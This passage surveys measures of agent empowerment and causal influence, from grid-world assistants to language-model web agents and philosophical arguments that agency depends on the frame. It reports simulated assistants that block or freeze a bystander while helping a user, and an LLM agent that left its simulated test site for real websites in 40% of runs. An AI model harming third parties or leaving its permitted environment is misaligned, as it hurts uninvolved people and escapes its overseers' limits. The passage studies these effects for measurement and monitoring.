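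Measuring how much an agent's actions affect an outcome can reveal a loss of control that a list of reachable states would miss. If a helper turns on the lights every evening whatever a resident does, the resident's room can still be lit, but the resident no longer has any control over whether it is.

### When helping one person harms another

Yang and colleagues call an action a local trade-off if it increases the user's present and future empowerment but reduces the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. Their theorem shows how a trained assistant that takes such actions more often than the reference can disempower the bystander. If each action reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits and the trained assistant takes ten more of them, the loss is at least 2 bits. The bystander then ends up disempowered if everything else the assistant does differently restores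 less than 2 bits.

An assistant can lower a bystander's empowerment by blocking a bottleneck. Suppose the bystander is in the middle of a room of 3 by 3 cells, with a one-cell doorway to an identical room. In five steps they can reach 17 cells, which gives 4.09 bits of empowerment. If the assistant pushes a box into the doorway, they can reach only 9, and their empowerment falls to 3.17 bits. If blocking the doorway also increases the user's empowerment, perhaps by clearing a path elsewhere, there is a local trade-off between the user's empowerment and the bystander's.

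The proof has a gap, because the loss assigned to each action includes the effects of whatever the trained assistant does next. Suppose an assistant first does the bystander a favour worth 1.5 bits. It then shuts a gate in two moves, which helps the user but takes 1 bit from the bystander. The reference assistant would have left the gate open at either point, so each move counts as a loss of 1 bit. The theorem therefore compares a loss of 2 bits with a gain of 1.5 and predicts disempowerment, but the bystander is 0.5 bits better off. One could repair the proof by calculating each action's loss as if the assistant returned to the reference policy immediately afterwards.

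Even after this repair, the theorem wouldn't predict which assistants make such trade-offs. To find out, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of simulated 5-by-5 grid worlds. Each contains a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander follow planned routes to their goals, and a new goal appears whenever either reaches one.

The researchers generated 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. In each layout, they trained one assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach an inferred goal. Neither objective included the bystander. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted randomly.

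| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to help with the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box, without having a body | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the two objectives could be due to chance for the two kinds of assistant with a body, but it was far too large to be chance for the other two. Since the layouts were the same for both objectives, the harm must depend on the assistant's objective as well as on the layout. The percentages count small losses along with large ones, so they don't show how much control the bystanders lost. They also come from layouts chosen so that boxes could trap the user at the start, which gives the assistant something useful to do.

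### Why more capable assistants sometimes did less harm

An assistant with a body takes up space, so it can get in a bystander's way. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. One that could also pull boxes sometimes built a narrow passage and stood inside it. An assistant without a body can't block the bystander this way. Yang and colleagues suggest that its ability to move any box also gives it more ways to help the user, which makes it less likely to harm the bystander by accident.

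The power to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. An assistant working towards the user's goal often froze the bystander when the two people were close together. Yang and colleagues think it did so because the bystander's movements got in the way of the goal. The assistants that maximised the user's empowerment had less reason to freeze the bystander, because they already calculated that empowerment as if the bystander would move at random.

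The 27% figure may also be low because the reference assistant chooses at random from all its available actions, which in this condition include freezing the bystander. The bystander therefore has less control under the reference assistant than if nobody ever froze them, so a trained assistant that rarely freezes the bystander can more easily leave them with more control than the reference assistant does. This also makes the 96% more striking, because those assistants left the bystander with less control than one that froze people at random.

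### The reference policy and the people

In another layout, whether the trained assistant disempowers the bystander depends on the reference it is compared with. The bystander starts in a corner with a box blocking the way out. The trained assistant leaves the box alone because moving it wouldn't help the user. A random assistant sometimes moves the box by accident, so the trained assistant leaves the bystander with less power than the random one does. If the reference were an assistant that does nothing, the trained assistant would have done no harm.

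Each reference measures something different. Comparing the trained assistant with one that does nothing shows what changes when someone switches the trained one on. Comparing it with a considerate assistant would show how much control the bystander could have had, and by that standard leaving the box in place is a failure. A random assistant is easy to define in any world, but it is harder to justify as a reference because nobody would install one, and its actions can help or harm the bystander by accident, which changes the result.

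The experiments also calculate empowerment differently from the definition, which uses everyone's actual policies. In the experiments, the program tries each of the bystander's first actions equally often, moves everyone, including the assistant, at random after that, and records where the bystander is after three steps.

This avoids a problem with the definition, which would give a bystander who always takes the best route little or no effective empowerment because their actions hardly vary. But it also means a state's score doesn't depend on what the trained assistant would do next. For example, an assistant that waits beside a doorway and steps into it whenever the bystander approaches would barely lower the score until it moved. The experiments therefore measure control lost because of where the assistant has put itself and the boxes, or because of a freeze already under way, but largely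 miss control lost because the assistant is ready to intervene.

Yang and colleagues kept the simulated people's behaviour fixed to isolate the assistant's effect, and they leave bystanders who adapt for later work. A real bystander who found an assistant standing on their goal might reduce the harm by waiting for it to leave, asking the user to move it, or blocking the user in return. They might also give up and stop using the space, which could hide the harm because the assistant would no longer need to block them. The study's percentages therefore show that training an assistant to help one person can easily harm another in these small worlds, but they aren't estimates of how often this would happen among real people.

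One remedy is to train the assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Training on the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each person, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what actions each of them can take.

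## How measured values depend on the estimator and the choice of variables

In a small simulated grid, a program can try every action in every state and calculate empowerment from the results. Nobody has a complete table of outcome probabilities for a robot arm or a language model that browses the web, so researchers have to estimate the agent's influence from recorded behaviour. The estimate can be too low or too high, and even an exact value depends on which variables they record.

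### Guessing the action from the outcome

One common method trains a decoder, usually a neural network, to work out which action an agent took from what happened next. If the decoder gives action a the probability q(a | s) after outcome s, then

I(A;S) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A | S)].

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the outcome. The second term is never positive, and is 0 only if the decoder is always right and certain. The two sides are equal only if the decoder's probabilities are the true ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit this variational lower bound to Barber and Agakov (2003).

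Suppose a fair coin sets the position of the unreliable lever, with q = 0.5. The lamp then matches the lever on 75% of trials, and the two share 0.19 bits of mutual information. A decoder that takes the lamp's state as input must assign some probability to the matching lever position.

| Probability given to the matching position | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 |
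| 0.9 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | −0.67 |

A decoder that is too cautious, too confident or too simple understates the lever's influence. With the scrambled lever, anyone who knows how the hidden coin landed can work out the lever's position from the lamp, so the true value is 1 bit. But a decoder that can only add up separate evidence from the coin and the lamp estimates 0 at best, because neither is evidence of the lever's position on its own. A low estimate can therefore mean that the agent has little influence or that the decoder is poor.

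The bound holds only if researchers score the decoder on trials it was not trained on. Otherwise the decoder can memorise which action went with which record, and the estimate will be too high. Simple counting also overestimates influence when outcomes rarely repeat. If someone describes a lamp in different words after every trial, each description occurs with only one action, so counting assigns 1 bit of influence to a lever that isn't connected to the lamp.

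### Influence over one object at a time

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, estimated influence in the other direction, by predicting outcomes from actions. A robot arm can move an object only when it is close enough to touch it, so they wanted a separate value for each situation and each object. Their measure, causal action influence, is the mutual information between the arm's action and the object's next state in a given situation, with all actions equally likely. They estimate it in three steps:

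1. Train a network to predict the object's next state, as a normal distribution, from the situation and the action.
2. Draw K actions at random and predict the result of each.
3. Mix the K predictions together, and average how far each one departs from the mixture, measured by relative entropy.

If the network's predictions are correct, the estimate is on average too low, and it approaches the true value as K grows. For an ordinary switch, the true value is 1 bit. With K = 2, both draws pick the same position half the time, and the switch then seems to have no effect, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. The average rises to 0.78 bits with K = 4 and 0.99 bits with K = 64. If the network predicts effects that don't exist, the estimate can also be too high.

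Seitzer and colleagues used two simulations to test how well the measure detects whether the agent could influence an object. In one, the agent slid an object along a line by hitting it. In the other, a robot arm picked up an object and moved it. The table shows average precision, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Method | Sliding | Picking up |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
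| Contact between agent and object | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Entropy | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights of a neural network | 0.13 | 0.44 |

Contact is an imperfect guide because an arm can influence an object without touching it. If the arm is close enough to hit the object but moves away, the object stays put only because of that movement. By this reasoning, every action in such a situation counts as influencing the object. Corcoll and colleagues had rejected this consequence, but Seitzer and colleagues accept it. They conclude that their method can identify situations in which an agent has influence, but not which particular actions caused a change.

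These results show that the measure distinguishes some influence from none, but they don't show that its values in bits are accurate. For the arm, the correct answers were approximate because the researchers inferred them from how far it could move in one step. The measure is also a lower bound on one-step empowerment, because it weights all actions equally. On the panel where one button in 100 lights the lamp, the measure would be 0.08 bits, while the empowerment is 1 bit.

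### Language-model agents

A language-model agent reads text about its surroundings and writes its actions as text, so the same situation can be worded in many ways. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents EELMA, a method for estimating such an agent's effective empowerment, which is the influence it has under the policy it actually follows.

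EELMA converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that mean the same. It then trains networks to distinguish the observation that came later in a run from observations taken from other runs. One version uses the agent's current observation and its action, and the other uses only the observation. The average difference between their scores estimates how much the action affects the future. Each version maximises a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound, so EELMA can overestimate or underestimate the effect.

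Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of two puzzles small enough for them to calculate the correct values: a 5-by-5 grid with boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which the agent moves four disks between three rods. EELMA's values for individual states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the correct ones. When the researchers reworded the descriptions, counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

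In the grid, an agent that reasoned in writing before each move had 0.19 bits of effective empowerment, compared with 0.01 for one that didn't. In the Tower of Hanoi, the two agents had 0.29 and 0.09 bits. Agents with more empowerment generally earned more reward, which was higher the sooner they reached their goals. Comparing empowerment with reward makes sense here because the agents pursued many different goals. An agent that always pursued the same goal in the same way would have no effective empowerment, however skilled it was.

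On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, Song and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. Empowerment and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four kinds of website, but showed no clear relation on the shopping sites. With all the results pooled, the correlation was only 0.39. Two cases show how the score can mislead:

- **Leaving the test.** On the Reddit tasks, one model had high empowerment but did badly. In 40% of its runs it had left the simulated site for real websites, where it visited many pages that had nothing to do with its task.
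- **Error messages.** In a simulated airline's customer service, three versions of the model Qwen2.5 scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, in order of size, and their rewards had the same order. (Three models would match in this way one time in six by chance.) In a simulated shop, where all three failed at least 93% of the tasks, the order of empowerment was reversed. The smaller models kept inventing invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages.

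The invalid commands did influence what happened next, but the score was high partly because EELMA counts differently worded errors as different outcomes. If it counted them all as "the command failed", the errors would carry less information.

In another test, the agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before they could manage a shop's website. One agent did this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. Song and colleagues suggest that such scores could help people notice when an agent gains access to something important. True values can't be negative, and Song and colleagues attribute the negative scores to their approximation, whose error here is about a third as large as the score for a valid login. The scores are therefore better for ranking actions than for measuring how many bits of influence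 each has.

### Agency gain

In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) proposes a measure that needs no probabilities. Two networks predict the next observation, and only one of them receives the agent's action. The measure, called agency gain, is the squared error of the network without the action minus the squared error of the network with it.

Ye tested agency gain on a recurrent neural network with fewer than 100,000 parameters. The network received four noisy, wave-like signals, and its actions changed one of them. When it chose whichever of four candidate actions made the two predictions differ most, knowing the action removed an average of 84% of the prediction error over five runs. When Ye trained the network directly to increase agency gain, it settled on a nearly constant action and the gain fell to about 0. The second network can't learn anything from a constant action, so agency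 gain, like effective empowerment, measures influence only while the agent varies its actions.

Squared error also has limits. Like the average effect, agency gain is 0 for the shower tap that leaves the mean temperature unchanged, because knowing that the tap is open doesn't change the best single guess. The gain also depends on the units. Reducing an error from 2 to 1 and reducing one from 101 to 100 both give a gain of 1, but for a normally distributed signal the first reduction corresponds to 0.5 bits and the second to 0.007.

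To test whether the network's own causal role mattered, Ye built a control in which noise replaced the network's actions. The noise had the same mean, variance and autocorrelation (the similarity between successive values) as the actions, but did not depend on the network's state. Ye trained both systems to keep a record of whether they were acting. Accuracy reached 95.3% in the original and 91.9% in the control. After 5,000 more steps without this training, accuracy was 94.9% in the original and 53.9%, close to chance, in the control.

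This is evidence that the record lasts longer when it helps the system predict the effects of its own actions, although the comparison of ways to choose actions was the only one Ye repeated over several runs. The result doesn't validate agency gain. The gain was already positive early in training, when the actions were random, because knowing any input that affects a signal helps predict that signal.

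### A lower bound from interaction logs

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower bound on goal revelation, the information that a course of events gives about a person's goal, that needs only two averages from a system's logs. One is P, the share of runs in which the person's goal was satisfied. The other is K, the average number of goals that a run satisfies, whether or not the person wanted them. With N equally likely goals,

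goal revelation ≥ P log₂[P/(K/N)] + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − K/N)].

K/N is the success rate from pairing each run with a goal picked at random. The right-hand side is the relative entropy between the real success rate and this chance rate. It is a lower bound because it uses only whether each run satisfied the goal and ignores everything else an observer could learn from the run.

Suppose a system offers 4 goals, people reach theirs in 80% of runs, and the average run satisfies one goal. Chance success is 1/4, so the bound is

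0.8 log₂(0.8/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.75) = 1.34 − 0.38 = 0.96 bits.

Four goals allow at most 2 bits. By the inequalities described earlier, the people's closed-loop empowerment must also be at least 0.96 bits. If the average run satisfied two goals instead of one, the same success rate would guarantee only 0.28 bits, because half the runs would succeed by chance.

The 80% is an estimate. If it comes from 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, which puts the bound between about 0.7 and 1.2 bits. Someone also has to record which goal each person had, decide what counts as satisfying it, and choose where one run ends and the next begins.

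The assumption of equally likely goals can matter more than any of these. Suppose 97% of people want the first of the four goals and the system always delivers it, whatever anyone does. The formula gives 1.76 bits, even though nobody has any control. Averaging the success rate over the four goals instead of over all the runs avoids this error, because the average is then 25%, the same as chance, and the bound is 0.

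A high bound doesn't guarantee success either. The interface with two goals that works 90% of the time has a bound of 0.65 bits. If someone swaps its connections so that people always get the wrong goal or none, the bound rises to 0.86 bits, because failing every time is further from chance. One therefore has to check that P is above K/N. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the bound for monitoring systems but not as a training target, since rewarding a system for its own measurements would corrupt them.

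### Hidden variables and boundaries

Even with perfect data and a perfect estimator, the result would depend on the frame, meaning the choice of variables, time step and agent boundary. The unreliable lever at q = 0.5 has two hidden variables: whether the lamp follows the lever, and how the coin lands. When we calculate causal action influence, we can include neither, either or both in the situation. The average over situations for each choice is as follows.

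| Hidden variables included | Influence of the lever (bits) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.19 |
| Only the coin | 0.31 |
| Only whether the lamp follows the lever | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 |

Seitzer and colleagues prove that their measure is a version of arrow strength for a single situation, as long as the policy doesn't depend on the situation. That is why the last row matches the lever's arrow strength.

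Moving the boundary of the agent also changes the measured value. Suppose a person's hand slips to the wrong position of an ordinary switch on a tenth of trials. If we count the hand as part of the agent, the agent's action is the position of the switch, and its empowerment over the lamp is 1 bit. If we count the hand as part of the surroundings, the action is the position the person intended, and empowerment is 0.53 bits.

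### The argument that agency depends on the frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is true of agency in general, and that no measurement of it makes sense without a frame. They start from a definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues (2009), which they restate as four conditions, and argue that each one depends on a choice:

1. **An agent is separate from its surroundings.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as an object they are using. For a learning program, we could include its random-number generator or leave it out, and even the best policy can depend on which we do.
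2. **An agent is the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball doesn't knock itself down. Kenton and colleagues' procedure makes this kind of distinction, but whether it finds an agent depends on which variables the causal model contains.
3. **An agent has goals.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 °C could have the goal of setting it to 20 °C. To exclude such trivial goals we need a further principle, such as Dennett's test of whether talk of goals is useful.
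4. **An agent adapts.** A program that always gives the same response to the same input changes its output when the input changes, but never changes its rule. Whether it adapts depends on which kind of change counts.

They conclude that agency also depends on the frame, since it requires all four conditions. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof for later work.

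Abel and colleagues argue that the other three conditions would depend on the frame even if everyone agreed on the boundary. This addresses the possible objection that a new boundary defines a new system, so the answer should be expected to change.

Another reply is that the premises are weaker than the conclusion. The second premise is only that in some cases two plausible sets of variables give different answers, and the fourth premise covers "many" systems. So some systems could still get the same answer in every plausible frame. For example, a rock that never responds to anything may fail the fourth condition however we describe it.

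A choice can also be necessary without being arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues repeatedly call it arbitrary. Experiments rule out some choices. The broken thermostat's setting stays the same if we replace its heater with a cooler or change the weather, which is evidence against treating 20 °C as a goal that guides it. The purpose of a measurement rules out other choices. If we want to know whether a person can use the scrambled lever, we shouldn't assume that they can see its coin.

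In physics, a passenger's speed can be 0 relative to the train and 200 km/h relative to the track. This doesn't make speed arbitrary, because a simple rule converts one value into the other. Abel and colleagues don't offer such a rule for agency, or a principle for choosing between frames. They suggest that Dennett's idea could be developed into such a principle, by preferring the frame that best predicts or explains a system's behaviour.

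In *The Mechanistic and Normative Structure of Agency*, Winning (2019) had already defended a different view, which he calls internal perspectivalism. He agrees that whether something is an agent depends on a perspective, but denies that the perspective is external. If he is right, an outside observer can't settle the question just by choosing a convenient frame.

### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining, which means treating several states as one, usually lowers a measured value. For example, describing the eight-level brightness dial only as "dim" or "bright" reduces its empowerment from 3 bits to 1. But coarse-graining can raise some measures.

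Suppose a panel has four buttons and a lamp with four colours. Each of the first three buttons turns the lamp red, orange or yellow at random, and the fourth turns it blue. If someone presses all four equally often, the button and the colour share 0.81 bits of information. If we group the first three buttons into one setting and call their colours "warm", the panel becomes a switch between warm and blue. When its two settings are equally likely, the setting and the colour share 1 bit.

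The quantity in this example is the mutual information between cause and effect when an experimenter sets every state of the cause equally often. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel calls it effective information. He argues that when a coarse description has higher effective information than a detailed one, the coarse level has more causal power, and he calls this causal emergence.

The panel shows why this conclusion is controversial. In the detailed description, "equally often" means pressing the fourth button on a quarter of trials, but in the coarse one it means half.

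| Description of the panel | Effective information (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, four colours | 0.81 | 1 |
| Two groups of buttons, two groups of colours | 1 | 1 |

Empowerment is the same in both rows because it already uses the best probabilities for the buttons. Coarse-graining cannot raise it, since anything a person can do with groups of buttons they can also do with single buttons. The rise in effective information comes entirely from the change in how often someone presses each button. Hoel accepts the connection with capacity and compares a good coarse description to a code that makes better use of a noisy channel.

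In their 2022 critique of Hoel's theory, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee object that the equal probabilities come from outside the system. They also point out that an intervention on a group of states can be ambiguous. On this panel, it makes no difference which of the first three buttons someone presses. But if the third button always gave yellow, the effect of "press one of the first three" would depend on which button someone pressed, and averaging over the three would hide this.

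### Letting the boundary move

In *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model*, Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia propose measuring agency by how the agent's boundary moves, rather than fixing the boundary in advance. At each moment, they draw it around the set of parts with the highest integrated information, written Φ. This quantity measures how much of a system's cause-and-effect structure would disappear if one cut the system into two parts at its weakest point.

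Their model has three units: a sensor, a motor and an environment. The sensor affects the motor, the motor affects the environment and the sensor, and the environment affects the sensor. Let Δ be the Φ of the sensor and motor alone minus the Φ of all three units. The proposed measure is

A = average of |Δ| − |average of Δ|.

If Δ is always positive or always negative, the boundary never moves and A is 0. If Δ is 0.1 half the time and −0.1 the other half, A is 0.1.

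When the motor had little effect on the sensor, all three units formed the most integrated system. When it had a strong effect, the sensor and motor formed that system by themselves and were almost insensitive to the environment. A was above 0 only in a narrow range of intermediate strengths, where the system's boundary moved back and forth. Aguilera and colleagues interpret this as an agent that opens and closes its connection with the world.

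They then used simulated evolution to produce agents that tried to stay in the light while moving between two squares. At most strengths of the connection between agent and environment, most of the best agents had an A of 0. The main exception was an intermediate strength, where the researchers think the task was possible but not easy. So an agent can do its task well without any agency in this sense.

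The measure removes one choice, but someone still has to choose the three units, the time step and the two sets to compare. It also doesn't show what moves the boundary. Φ depends on the state of all the units, so a change in either the agent or the environment could move the boundary.

### Comparisons that survive a change of frame

The two levers show that changing the frame can reverse a ranking.

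| Levers compared | Hidden variables left out (bits) | Hidden variables included (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable, q = 0.6 and q = 0.5 | 0.28 and 0.19 | 0.6 and 0.5 |
| Unreliable, q = 0.5, and scrambled | 0.19 and 0 | 0.5 and 1 |

The first ranking holds in both frames because the worse lever is the better one with added noise. Disconnecting the lever with q = 0.6 on a random sixth of trials turns it into one with q = 0.5, and added noise can't increase the information about the lever in either frame. In the second pair, neither lever is a noisier version of the other. Each is better in one respect, since the unreliable lever is more predictable and the scrambled one always makes a difference.

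Renaming states one for one, such as converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change any measure based on mutual information, but it does change agency gain. If no action changes the probabilities of anything in a detailed description, grouping states or leaving some out can't create an effect. It can hide one, though, as happens when we leave out the scrambled lever's coin.

In a deterministic world, an agent has at least as much control as another in every frame if it can reach every state the other can. For example, an agent that can walk through two rooms can reach at least as many places as one shut in the first, however we group the cells. But when each agent can reach states the other can't, which one has more control can depend on the grouping. The board of seven toggles gave 9 bits of empowerment and the four rooms gave 3.70, but if we record only whether anyone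 touched the toggles, the board gives 1 bit, less than the rooms.
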